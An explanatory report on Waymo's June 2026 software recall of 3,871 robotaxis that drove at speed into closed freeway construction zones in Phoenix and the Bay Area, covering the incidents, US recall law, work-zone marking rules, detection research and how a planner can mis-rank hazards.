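# Waymo's June 2026 recall of 3,871 robotaxis for entering closed freeway construction zones

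## What is a Waymo robotaxi, and what does it mean to recall one?

In June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, recalled 3,871 automated driving systems because its robotaxis could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a car without a human. The recall followed 13 reported entries into such zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May. Waymo had taken its driverless cars off freeways on May 19, about a month before the recall became public. It then changed the software and began returning cars to freeways on June 25, but more entries followed. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo stopped driverless freeway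 rides in all its markets, for the second time that year, and filed a new recall.

### How the car drives itself

Most Waymo robotaxis in 2026 are Jaguar I-PACE electric cars to which Waymo has added sensors and a computer. Passengers hail one with an app, and nobody sits in the driver's seat. The automated driving system (ADS), which Waymo markets as the "Waymo Driver", repeats roughly four steps many times a second. This is the textbook division, but in current systems the steps are less distinct, and models trained on driving data handle much of the processing in all of them.

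A Waymo robotaxi first senses its surroundings, using four kinds of sensor (Waymo, 2026). Cameras detect colour and lettering, which the car needs to recognise traffic lights and road signs. Lidar sends out laser beams and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections, which gives precise distances by day or night. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects, even in rain and snow. Microphones pick up sirens. The sensors overlap by design, so lidar and radar can compensate when glare or dirt obscures a camera's view, but the computer still depends mainly on the cameras for the words on a "ramp closed" sign.

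The second step is recognition. Software sorts the raw measurements into objects such as cars, cyclists, signs and cones. Construction zones make this difficult because the meaning of the objects depends on how they are arranged. A line of cones slanting across a lane means the lane has ended, while one cone on the shoulder means very little.

The car also uses a map that Waymo prepares in advance, which includes lanes, ramps and speed limits. The map covers road beyond the range of the car's sensors, but it shows the road as it was at the last update, and a work crew can make it wrong in half an hour. If a closure isn't added to the map in time, the car has to detect it with its sensors.

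Last, the software chooses a path. It predicts what the other road users will do, compares the courses open to the car and picks the one that scores best on safety, traffic rules and progress toward the destination. These aims can conflict, as when the car must cross a painted line to get round debris, so the result depends on how much weight the software gives to each. A car can therefore go wrong at this stage even when it has recognised everything around it. Waymo's own description of the defect, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), allows for both sorts of failure: the cars did not recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US agency that oversees vehicle defects and recalls. A Part 573 report is the defect report that a manufacturer must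 file with it.)

Waymo lets its cars drive without a human only on certain roads and in certain conditions, which make up its scope of operation. Engineers usually call this the operational design domain. Narrowing it is Waymo's quickest safety measure, because the company can keep cars away from a kind of road or weather before working out how to make them handle it. Waymo did so at least three times in the spring of 2026. After trouble with flooded roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated the cars' maps, and NHTSA recorded that every affected car had those changes by April 20. After cars entered closed construction zones in Phoenix in April, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On May 19, after cars entered closed zones in the Bay Area, it removed freeways from the scope altogether.

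### What remote assistance can and cannot do

Human agents advise the driverless cars remotely, but the software may follow or discard their advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the agents do not watch over particular cars but respond when the ADS sends a request about a situation it cannot resolve. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A subgroup based in the United States, the Event Response Team, deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

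Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in a letter that its remote assistance staff "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle" (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Some US staff can, however, prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph to get it out of a traffic lane. Waymo said it had never used this outside training.

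How much these people matter is disputed. Senator Markey's office, in a report on seven companies' remote operations, called their role important and little understood, and argued that a car with no safety driver needs far stricter safeguards for remote help than one with a human at the wheel. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that "highly automated" describes the cars better than "autonomous" because so many people work behind the scenes. Under the arrangement Waymo described in February, remote help begins when the car requests it. This is a weakness in construction zones, because nothing would trigger a request if the software has not registered a closed lane as a problem.

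### The freeway service

Waymo carried the public only on city streets until November 12, 2025, when it opened freeways at all hours to some riders in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, starting with those who had signed up to try new features. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025), no other US robotaxi company had offered driverless highway rides before. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reported that employees and their guests had been taking such rides for more than a year. Waymo also extended its Bay Area territory to cover the whole Peninsula from San Francisco to San Jose and its airport, a trip that is impractical on surface streets.

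Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) listed Austin and Atlanta as next for freeway driving. Freeway service began in Miami on April 16, 2026, five days after the first Phoenix entry into a closed construction zone. The roads that opened to the cars that day included Interstate 95 and the Dolphin and Palmetto expressways, according to WLRN's *Waymo is headed to the highway, and Miami is welcome to ride* (2026). By November, the service also included Austin. In *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, Aguilar Prieto (2026) counted five of Waymo's 13 operating areas with freeway driving, not including Atlanta: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

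Waymo said at the launch that its tests had shown the cars could operate safely at higher speeds, according to the San Antonio Observer's *Waymo Launches Freeway Robotaxi Rides For First Time*. Higher speeds leave the software much less time to respond to a sign or a row of cones, since a car covers about 37 feet a second at 25 mph and about 95 feet at 65 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, from roughly 30 feet at 25 mph to 200 feet at 65 mph with firm braking on dry pavement. The energy the car would bring into a collision grows by the same factor, nearly seven.

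Stopping safely is also harder on a freeway. On a city street, a robotaxi that cannot interpret the scene can usually stop and wait for advice, with little more than inconvenience to other drivers. A car that stops in a freeway lane endangers the traffic behind it, and one that has driven past a "ramp closed" sign may have no exit for a mile or more. The closed area may contain people on foot and parked machinery, and a crew working behind cones does not expect traffic at 65 mph.

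### Two generations of hardware

The recall covers Waymo's 5th-generation ADS, which the Jaguars use. A 6th generation began driving without a human driver in 2026, at first carrying only Waymo employees and their guests. It goes into the Ojai, a van built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, and into the Hyundai IONIQ 5. The most visible difference between the two generations is the number of sensors, which Electrek reports.

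| | 5th generation | 6th generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 |
| Vehicles | Jaguar I-PACE | Ojai, Hyundai IONIQ 5 |

The car may detect just as much with fewer sensors. Waymo says that its new 17-megapixel cameras outperform the old ones, and that it has moved more of the processing onto chips of its own design. It mainly wants a cheaper system that it can fit to several types of vehicle at a factory near Phoenix, which it is expanding toward an output of tens of thousands of units a year. It also wants the new system to work in harsher winters.

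InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* described the recall as covering every car with the 5th-generation system, and added that the Ojai vans should not be affected. But the report filed with NHTSA distinguishes the systems by whether they were capable of driverless freeway operation. The recalled systems were, and the others were not. The newer vans were therefore left out because of where they could drive, and nothing in the filing suggests that anyone had found them better at recognizing traffic cones.

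### What a safety recall is

In US law, a recall means that the manufacturer reports a safety defect to the government and remedies it free of charge, which need not involve a visit to a dealer. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* defines a defect as including "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment, which is circular but very broad. Its definition of motor vehicle safety narrows the scope to protecting the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury in them. According to NHTSA's booklet for car owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*, steering parts that suddenly break are safety defects, but a dead radio or rust on a body panel is not.

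This scheme applies less obviously to driving software than to a steering rod, and some public commenters on NHTSA's draft guidance questioned whether software was "equipment" at all. In the final version, an enforcement bulletin that is guidance and not a binding rule, NHTSA (2016) responded that it considers software, including updates, to be motor vehicle equipment. The agency claims the same powers over fully self-driving cars as over older technology such as carburetors. The bulletin also explains, based on decades of court cases, that the law requires little to establish a defect. The number of failures must be more than trivial, but it need not be a substantial share of the total. The engineering cause need not be known. If the cause of a software hazard is known, a defect exists even if nothing has yet gone wrong on the road. No one has to have been hurt, either. In a 1977 case about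 General Motors carburetors that could start engine fires, the court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries would be unreasonable.

By these standards, 13 entries into construction zones among 3,871 cars, with no reported injuries, can be enough for a recall. The ratio is also a poor guide to how widespread the fault was. Cars that run the same software share its faults, whereas a cracked wheel may affect only one car. Waymo put the proportion of recalled systems with the defect at 100 percent.

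Manufacturers make most recall decisions voluntarily, before NHTSA becomes involved, according to the NHTSA booklet. However, a company that finds a safety defect in its product must report and fix it. If the company does not act, NHTSA can investigate, request a recall and finally order one. The company can challenge the order in federal court, where the agency has the burden of proof. In this case, Waymo's internal Safety Board decided on the recall without an order from NHTSA.

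The law lets the manufacturer of a defective vehicle choose between repair, replacement and refund, and new software counts as a repair. According to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert*, manufacturers must fix dangerous faults for free, whether the faults are mechanical, electrical or in software. A recalled robotaxi therefore doesn't have to be taken anywhere if a software update can fix it.

Normally, the manufacturer then has to write to every registered owner, as federal law requires, and wait for people to bring in their cars, which some never do. Waymo owns every car in this recall, so it had nobody to notify, and it entered "No Dealers" and "No Owners" in the form's fields for the dates of the letters. Riders had nothing to install or book. According to Waymo's amended July 2 report to NHTSA, the company started updating the cars on June 16, and by June 29 every vehicle capable of driverless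 operation had the new software.

Waymo could have sent out the same update without a recall. The recall put the defect and its remedy on the public record and brought the fix under federal supervision. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the agency's letter acknowledging the recall, states that Waymo must submit eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. The agency can reopen the matter if the remedy looks inadequate.

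## What happened in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area?

In its report to NHTSA, Waymo described the 13 entries into closed freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix over two weekends in April, and seven were in the Bay Area on Monday, May 18.

| Date (2026) | Area | Entries | How the cars got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 | Past ramp-closure signs into a pre-planned construction zone |
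| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 | Past ramp-closure signs into pre-planned construction zones |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Between cones into closed lanes with active construction |

Press reports got some of these details wrong. KGUN 9, an Arizona television station, dated the Bay Area entries to May 19, the day Waymo's Field Safety Committee met about them. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) said all seven happened in San Francisco, though Waymo specified only the Bay Area. Waymo amended its report on July 2 but did not change the dates or counts.

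Other outlets did not distinguish between the two kinds of entry. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) implies that cars passed ramp-closure signs in both states. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) also mentions flashing lights, which match a passenger's account but are not in Waymo's report. Which kind of entry occurred matters for judging what Waymo did in April, because keeping a car off a closed ramp is a different problem from keeping it out of a closed lane beside an open one.

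### Phoenix: past the ramp signs

The Phoenix entries happened during pavement repairs on State Route 51, a freeway that runs north from near the city centre. KGUN 9 reported that the Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) had confirmed the location.

In its public notice for the second weekend, ADOT (2026) listed northbound State Route 51 as closed from Interstate 10 to Colter Street, from 9 p.m. on Friday, April 17, to 5 a.m. on Monday, April 20. It seems very likely that the five cars drove into this closure more than a day after it began, so there had probably been enough time to add it to a map.

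The whole northbound side was shut, and drivers had to rely on signs at the ramps to know not to enter. Waymo's cars did not recognise the signs and drove past them. The company did not tell NHTSA how far the cars went, how they got out or whether anyone was riding in them. It also did not give the times of the five entries that Sunday. If they were spread over the day, Waymo had hours to notice the first and steer the rest of the fleet away, but if they happened within a few minutes, it had little chance to do so.

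### The April restriction

The Field Safety Committee began meeting on April 20, the day after the five entries and nine days after the first entry. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of closures.

Waymo did not tell NHTSA where this restriction applied or when it ended. It may have applied only in Phoenix, since all six entries had happened there. Waymo's cars were driving on some Bay Area freeways on May 18, so by then the restriction had either ended or did not cover all of the freeways there. Waymo's description of the mitigations is almost as vague. Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, gave the example of telling cars not to drive in mapped construction zones in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He may well be right, but Waymo's wording would also cover other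 changes.

Some of the information the cars needed already exists in a form computers can use. Scott Moura of UC Berkeley's Institute of Transportation Studies told Johns (2026), in *Trapped in a haywire Waymo*, that highway agencies feed construction data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. Experts recommended better sharing of such data, among other steps, to companies like Waymo.

### The Bay Area: between the cones

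On May 18, seven cars entered lanes under construction on freeways that were still partly open. They had been driving in open lanes and passed between the cones marking off the lane beside them. Crews usually leave wide gaps between cones on fast roads, so a car can pass through a line of them without touching any.

Waymo did not name the freeways or describe any of the seven entries separately. The only detailed account of such a drive comes from a passenger, Elliot Slade, who was riding home to San Francisco's Mission District with his fiancée. He posted about it on X on May 19, with video, and later gave television interviews.

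Slade told Johns that they were about five minutes into a trip along Highway 101 when the car came to a construction zone with signs, lights, cones and merging lanes. Shortly before things went wrong, "a remote operator or something came on board" and told the couple to keep their seat belts on, according to a post quoted in Charles's *Waymo Passenger Documents Terrifying Ride As Robotaxi Flees Police*. The car tried to merge, and when it could not, it went through the cones, sped up and swerved around construction trucks. A highway patrol car chased it, and Slade heard someone repeatedly shouting "Stop Waymo".

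Slade told the television station KPIX that the car was going 70 mph, in an interview quoted by The Washington Times (2026). He said he felt helpless because he could not get into the driver's seat and "no one was picking up". The burst of speed lasted about 20 seconds, according to Tangermann's *Waymo Pulled Its Cars From the Freeway After One Fled Police*. At a steady 70 mph, a car travels about 2,000 feet in that time.

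The car then left the construction zone, took an exit and stopped in a residential neighbourhood. A Waymo representative came on the line, said the ride had looked stressful and asked whether the couple wanted to continue. They got out and took an Uber home. Waymo offered them three free rides worth up to $40 each, which Tangermann misreported as $40 in total. A month later, Slade had used Waymo once more and said he did not want to use it again.

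### How far other evidence supports the account

Slade's account broadly matches what Waymo told NHTSA about the May 18 entries: a car on a Bay Area freeway drove at speed through cones into a closed lane next to an open one. The details rest mostly on his word and his video. Waymo's report gives no speed for any of the 13 entries, only the phrase "at speed" in its description of the defect, so the 70 mph figure can't be checked against it.

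Some indirect evidence supports the reported police chase. Slade noted that sirens can be heard in his video, and Waymo told NHTSA in July that its new software also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in construction zones. The company would have had little reason to add that if the cars had been responding well. Headlines that described the robotaxi as fleeing the police go further than this evidence, since the car may only have failed to respond to the siren.

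The claim that a person was driving has less support. SFist (2026) reported that one of Slade's videos showed a remote operator taking over the car before it entered the construction zone, but Slade said only that someone, or something, came on and spoke about seat belts. Waymo says its remote assistance staff cannot steer a car. The voice could have belonged to someone whose job is to talk to riders. It is unknown whether anyone was also advising the car at that moment.

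Waymo also has not confirmed that this ride was one of the seven, though it probably was. Koopman counted it among them, and The Washington Times implied the same, but neither cited the company. The only real doubt is the date, because Slade's May 19 post said the ride had gone wrong "tonight". A ride late on May 18 would fit Waymo's count, but one that began after midnight would fall outside it.

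### The May pause

The Field Safety Committee met on May 19 and restricted freeway driving again. This time the cars were to stay off freeways until Waymo had identified and addressed the root causes. Waymo reported that the recalled systems, all of them freeway-capable, were produced from March 17, 2022, to May 19, 2026, the day it removed freeways from the cars' scope of operation.

The public learned of the pause two days later, on Thursday, May 21, when Waymo confirmed it to Roy and Gomes (2026). *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* listed San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami as the places where riders had been able to take freeway trips. Service on city streets continued, but Bay Area riders could not take freeway trips to San Francisco's airport over the Memorial Day weekend. Waymo had also paused all service in Atlanta because an empty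 robotaxi had stopped in flood water there the day before.

Waymo mentioned no specific incident. It said it was working "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software" and, according to SFist, that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That figure combines freeways and city streets, so it is little help in judging how the cars performed on freeways. The number of times the cars had entered closed construction zones became public only with the June recall.

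Because of that delay, some June coverage made the pause look like a response to the recall. On June 23, Knutsson (2026) wrote in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* that Waymo was "now" pulling back its freeway operations, although it had done so five weeks earlier.

Waymo also told NHTSA that the committee had acted on May 19 in view of the seven Bay Area entries "and other events". It did not describe the other events, and the July amendment repeats the phrase without explaining it. They could be more entries, near misses, or other problems around construction. Waymo listed 13 entries, but more may have occurred, so ABC7 News was right to write "at least 13".

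### What the April measures missed

Four weeks passed between the last Phoenix entries and the seven in the Bay Area. Whatever Waymo changed in April did not stop its cars from driving into freeway construction, though it is less clear whether the changes failed at their intended purpose. Better information about closures can keep a car off a closed ramp, but it helps less when a car is properly on an open freeway and has to stay out of a closed lane next to it, unless Waymo keeps its cars off every freeway where a crew is working. Waymo listed no entries past ramp signs after April 19, so the changes may have solved that narrower problem, although the unspecified "other events" could include some.

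Koopman was more critical, arguing that a company that put safety first would have started investigating on April 11 and taken its cars out of service without waiting for more of them to enter closed construction zones. Waymo's chronology lists no action between April 11 and April 20, but it omits when the company learned of the first entry. Koopman acknowledged that Waymo had not said whether it investigated immediately.

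His broader criticism is more convincing. He argued that such restrictions are hard to carry out because a company cannot expect to track every road hazard in real time. A list of known closures protects a car only from the closures on it, and the car still has to recognise any other construction zone itself. The Bay Area entries showed that it could not do so reliably. The change in the committee's terms for returning to freeways fits this criticism. The committee accepted operational changes in April but required Waymo to deal with the causes in May.

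### Collisions and injuries

None of the 13 entries is known to have caused a collision or injury. Waymo said it had no reports of either, according to Knutsson, and Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* also reported that there were none. Waymo's NHTSA filing mentions no crash, only that driving at speed in a construction zone "increases the potential for collisions".

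Slade did not describe a crash either, though he told Johns that there might have been one, or that the car might have hit someone on the road. Waymo wrote that its cars drove between the cones, while Slade wrote that his car "blasted through" them, which could mean that it knocked some over. Everything else publicly known about the cars' behaviour inside the closed zones comes from Waymo.

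## Why did the software drive into closed lanes?

In its report to NHTSA, Waymo said the software was failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, the software registers that the lane is or may be closed but treats another hazard as worse. Better cone detection would not fix that fault, because the car has already detected the cones and drives between them anyway.

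### Which fault lay behind which entries

For the six Phoenix entries, Waymo mentioned only the failure to recognise the ramp-closure signs and described no other hazard the cars might have been avoiding. For the seven Bay Area entries, it repeated the whole "and/or" phrase. All seven cars may have had both faults, some may have had one and some the other, or Waymo may not have known which faults were involved when it wrote the report.

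Waymo left the form's "Description of the cause" field blank in June and again in the amended version it sent to NHTSA on July 2, when every driverless car already had the new software. The public has no account of what produced either fault, whether a gap in the training data, a badly chosen setting or something else. Waymo may well have had an explanation by July 2, since its Field Safety Committee had made the return to freeways depend on finding the root causes, and the defect description is a partial answer.

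NHTSA listed the problem under self-driving software in its letter acknowledging the recall and mentioned neither fault. Waymo called the matter "an area of improvement" in its press statement, quoted in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*.

The best clue is in the July amendment, where Waymo listed better recognition of construction zones and a more appropriate priority for them as separate changes. Waymo would have had little reason to change the priority if recognition had been the only problem. At least in the Bay Area, the software probably had trouble recognizing construction zones and also gave them the wrong priority.

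### How crews mark a closure

*Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), part of the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) manual on signs and markings, sets the national rules for marking roadworks. It typically divides a work zone into four areas. Drivers learn what to expect from signs in the advance warning area, and cones or other devices in the transition area direct them out of their normal path. The work takes place in the activity area, and traffic returns to normal in the termination area.

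On a freeway, FHWA recommends placing three warning signs 5,140, 2,500 and 1,000 feet before a closure begins. A driver who passes the first sign at 65 mph has about 54 seconds before reaching the closure.

The cones then close the lane gradually, along a diagonal line called a taper. For speeds of 45 mph or more, FHWA gives its length as

L = W × S

where L is the length in feet, W is the width in feet by which traffic has to move over, and S is the speed in mph. Closing a 12-foot lane at 65 mph takes a taper of 780 feet, which a car covers in about eight seconds. The gap between cones in a taper, in feet, should be no more than the speed limit in mph, according to *Part 6K TTC Zone Channelizing Devices*, from California's version of the manual. At 65 mph that allows 65 feet, more than four times the length of a Jaguar I-PACE.

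This geometry is hard for software to interpret. At the widest spacing, the whole taper consists of thirteen cones, each only about a foot further into the lane than the one before. Two or three neighbouring cones look like a straight line along the edge of an open lane. To detect that the lane is ending, the software has to connect cones over several hundred feet, some of them partly hidden by traffic. It also has to treat the gaps between cones as a barrier.

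A vehicle can get much less warning of a closed entrance ramp. On city streets, FHWA recommends placing the nearest warning sign four to eight feet away for each mph of the speed limit. At 40 mph, that is 160 to 320 feet, or roughly three to five seconds. The Phoenix cars may have come to the ramps from such streets, although Waymo has not said so. If they did, missing a few signs in a few seconds would have been enough to put them on a closed freeway.

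Crews also adapt these layouts to the site. FHWA calls its sign distances approximate and notes that "Each TTC [temporary traffic control] zone is different." The work space may move as the job advances, and one project may have several work spaces miles apart. FHWA adds that night work normally offers an advantage only if crews can easily set up and remove the traffic control each night. A lane may therefore be open when one Waymo car passes in the evening and closed when the next one arrives.

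*Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), dated January 18, includes advice from Caltrans, California's road agency, for road agencies that want to help automated vehicles. Caltrans suggests using consistent types and spacing of signs, placing cones closer together or giving them wider reflective bands, and promptly removing lane markings that no longer apply. It is particularly concerned about half-removed markings, because driving systems can misread them and position the car wrongly. In its report, Waymo did not blame the way any site was marked.

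### How a planned closure reaches the car

A car can also learn of a closure from published data, before its sensors detect any cones. The road agency publishes where and when it will close a road. A company such as Waymo matches this information to the lanes on its own map and marks them as closed, and its cars plan their routes around them. The weekend closure of State Route 51 in Phoenix was an ideal case for this method because the whole northbound side was closed at times announced in advance.

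The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) has promoted a common format for such records, the Work Zone Data Exchange. USDOT's *Common Core Data Specification Reference Document* explains that many road agencies already kept data on their work zones, but each in its own way, which made the data costly for carmakers and navigation companies to use across jurisdictions. Adoption of the format is voluntary. USDOT lists Texas, Utah, Virginia, Washington and Wisconsin among the states whose departments publish feeds.

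Version 4.0 of the format added a feed for the equipment in use at a site, according to AASHTO Journal's *USDOT Upgrades Work Zone Data Exchange*. An agency can therefore report on roadside devices as well as its plans. The format also lets an agency report that workers are present and how confident it is, according to FHWA's *Work Zone Mobility and Safety Program*.

But FHWA also says that agencies with no information about individual lanes may describe the road as a whole. On a partly open freeway, the car can learn from such a record that there is work ahead, but not which lane to avoid. Even a detailed record may show only the planned work, and it becomes wrong if a crew starts early or moves its cones.

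Waymo has not said whether it used these feeds in April. Either its map did not show the Phoenix closures or the cars did not act on them. Waymo's first response included improving awareness of closures, which suggests that the map did not show them. If so, two safeguards failed in Phoenix, the map data and the sensors that should have detected closures missing from it.

### What researchers have found about recognising work zones

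Tests of other companies' and universities' software show that a system can handle ordinary roads well and still fail at roadworks, though they can't establish why Waymo's failed. One reason for such failures is that roadworks are rare in the images these systems learn from. For *ROADWork Dataset*, Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024) assembled more than 7,000 work-zone images from 18 US cities and labelled 15 kinds of object in them, including cones, drums, barriers and workers. They then used a detector trained on these images to search BDD100K, a large public set of driving images, and found work zones in only about 0.4 percent of it.

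Two general-purpose detectors, which can look for any object a user names, scored 2.9 and 4.2 out of 100 on the ROADWork images. The score, called average precision, is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones. An older, simpler detector scored 29.9 after training on the ROADWork collection, which is about seven times the better of those two scores but still far from reliable.

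Signs were even harder to read, especially at a distance. A standard program for reading text in photographs correctly read 56 percent of the words on temporary signs, but only 13 percent on signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the part of the image around each small sign raised this to 34.5 percent at best. A car at freeway speed needs to read a sign while the sign is still small in the image. Waymo's cameras are much better than the phones that took many of these pictures, so these figures don't estimate how well its cars would read signs. Nearly all the images also show daytime scenes in good weather, but crews often close freeways at night.

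Work zones also differ from place to place. Ghosh and colleagues found that adding pictures from more cities kept improving the detector, and that methods for adapting it to a new city without labelled pictures left large gaps in performance. This matters for Waymo because it opened freeway service in several metropolitan areas within six months.

Most of the ROADWork pictures come from city streets. For *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) recorded a German motorway work zone by day and night with six cameras and a lidar. They trained three types of detector on some of these recordings and compared them with the same types trained on general driving data. The scores below, out of 100, combine how many objects a detector found with how accurately it judged their position, size and direction.

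| Sensors used | Trained on the work zone (day / night) | Trained on general driving (day / night) |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 79.4 / 81.6 | 55.8 / 48.9 |
| Cameras only | 43.5 / 44.0 | 22.4 / 15.2 |
| Lidar and cameras | 76.6 / 77.7 | 15.7 / 24.5 |

Some of the difference must come from familiarity with the place, since Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same 6 to 7 kilometres of motorway. Still, the drop is large for every combination of sensors. The good lidar scores are encouraging for Waymo, whose cars carry several lidars, but lidar has limits with small objects. In the daytime recordings, an average of 89 laser points fell on each barrier or similar work-zone object, compared with 481 on each car. The test also covers only object detection, and a detector could find every cone without establishing which lane the cones close.

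In *WZPlanner*, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) came closer to that problem. They note that closures may be missing from a car's map, and they trained a model to draw the work zone's boundary, the lane lines and a safe path from the car's sensor data. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of real boundaries the model found with the share of its answers that were right. A perfect score is 1. An answer counted as right if it lay within half a metre of the true line.

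In simulated towns used in training, the model's camera version scored 0.97 on lane lines and 0.72 on work-zone boundaries. In new towns the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.17, and adding lidar did not help. After further training on real recordings, it scored 0.90 on lane lines and 0.51 on work-zone boundaries at a site held back for testing. Its paths there scored 0.99, so a model can sometimes produce a good path without drawing the boundary well, but these paths were easy compared with those in the simulations.

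When an earlier version of the model misclassified a work-zone boundary, it usually labeled it as a lane line. This is the most relevant result for the Bay Area entries, because drivers may cross many lane lines when they have reason to, such as to get around a stalled car. If software makes the same mistake with a row of cones, it would treat the closed lane as an ordinary empty lane.

Detecting the cones correctly may not be enough either. *WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language models, which learn from both pictures and text, as planners for driving. These models could detect cones and barriers, but they based their plans on cues learned from ordinary roads, such as traffic lights, and failed to draw the right conclusion from the cones. Training one model on written explanations of human drivers' decisions in work zones reduced the average error in its planned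 path by 9 percent, and a further round of training brought another 3 percent. The gains are modest, but they suggest that models need specific training to infer from cones that a lane is closed to them.

Waymo has far more data than any of these teams. Its public dataset, whose work-zone coverage Xie and colleagues rate as low, is a small sample of what the company has recorded, and Waymo's cars pass through thousands of construction zones every day. The studies make a recognition fault unsurprising, but only Waymo can know how often its software had it and under what conditions.

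### How a planner can rank the risks wrongly

A simple calculation, using invented numbers and not Waymo's code, shows how either fault can send a car between the cones. Suppose a car is in an open lane with a hazard close ahead, such as a merging truck. The next lane is free of traffic but lined with cones. The planner gives each path a penalty score and takes the path with the lower score.

Staying in the lane near the hazard carries a penalty of 8. Entering the coned lane carries an expected penalty of p × K, where p is the software's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that the lane is closed, and K is the penalty for driving into a closed lane. The car enters whenever p × K is less than 8.

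| Case | p | K | Cost of entering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor recognition | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | Enters |
| Poor ranking | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | Enters |
| Both moderately poor | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Enters |
| Both right | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | Stays out |

With poor recognition, the penalty for entering a closed lane is high enough, but the software estimates only a 2 percent chance that the lane is closed. With poor ranking, the car enters even though the software estimates that the lane is almost certainly closed. Better recognition couldn't keep that car out, because even if p rose to 1, the penalty for entering would be only 5, compared with 8 for staying out.

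Waymo's "and/or" could refer to the case with two moderate errors. An entry in that case would have no single cause, because correcting either error would keep the car out. Raising p to 0.9 brings the penalty for entering to 9, and raising K to 100 brings it to 50.

Making K very large would keep the car out of more closed lanes, but also out of more open ones. With K at 500, the car would refuse to enter a lane if it estimated even a 2 percent chance of a closure, so a few stray cones on the shoulder could keep it beside a dangerous truck. A careful human would also drive into a closed lane in some emergencies, for instance to avoid hitting a stopped car when the closed lane is clearly empty. A sensible ranking has to allow for that, so Waymo could not simply forbid its cars to cross a line of cones.

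The software's rating of the hazard can be wrong too. If it rated the merging truck at 95 instead of 8, the car would enter the closed lane even if p and K were both right, because 90 is less than 95. Waymo's phrase about wrongly prioritising other hazards fits this error and a low K equally well.

Waymo did not say what the other hazards were. The Washington Times reported that Elliot Slade, a passenger whose ride down Highway 101 was probably one of the seven, told an interviewer that the car "started freaking out" near the merge because the lanes "were kind of all merging". He said the car tried to merge, could not, and went through the cones. That would fit a planner that rated squeezing in among other cars as worse than entering the closed lane, but it would fit a failure to recognize the closure equally well.

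A real system may have no single number like K that an engineer can look up. If a model has learned to drive from examples, its ranking of risks and its ability to recognise things are both spread over millions of internal values. Having too few examples of closed freeway lanes could then make the model bad at both noticing and avoiding them. With such a model, Waymo would find it hard to attribute each entry to just one of these faults, which may be another reason for the "and/or".

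### Why a car already inside may keep its speed

The cars also kept driving at speed once they were in the zone, which was the second part of the defect. Software that still puts the chance of a closure at 2 percent would not slow down for one. A closed lane has no traffic, so software that misses the closure would treat it as the best lane on the road. Temporary speed limits may not slow the car much either, because FHWA advises agencies to design work zones so that the limit drops by no more than 10 mph where possible.

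The evidence of a closure can also weaken once the car has entered. The warning signs are then behind it, and the cones run alongside it much like a lane line. According to *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026), most work-zone detectors judge one camera image at a time and do not generally follow the car through the stages of approaching, entering, crossing and leaving a zone. Software of that kind would have no record that the car had just driven through a line of cones. Whether Waymo's software kept such a record is unknown, but the company's first description of the remedy in June included "detecting that the AV is within a construction zone", which implies that the old software did this badly or not at all.

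A ranking fault can have the same effect even if the car has detected that it is in a closed lane. In the worked example, K is a penalty for entering the lane, so it no longer affects the choice once the car is inside. Unless the planner adds a further penalty for every second in the closed lane, driving on adds nothing to the total. The alternatives do add penalties, because going back means crossing the cones into fast traffic, and stopping on a freeway is normally best avoided. The option with the lowest total penalty may then be to continue at full speed until the cones end.

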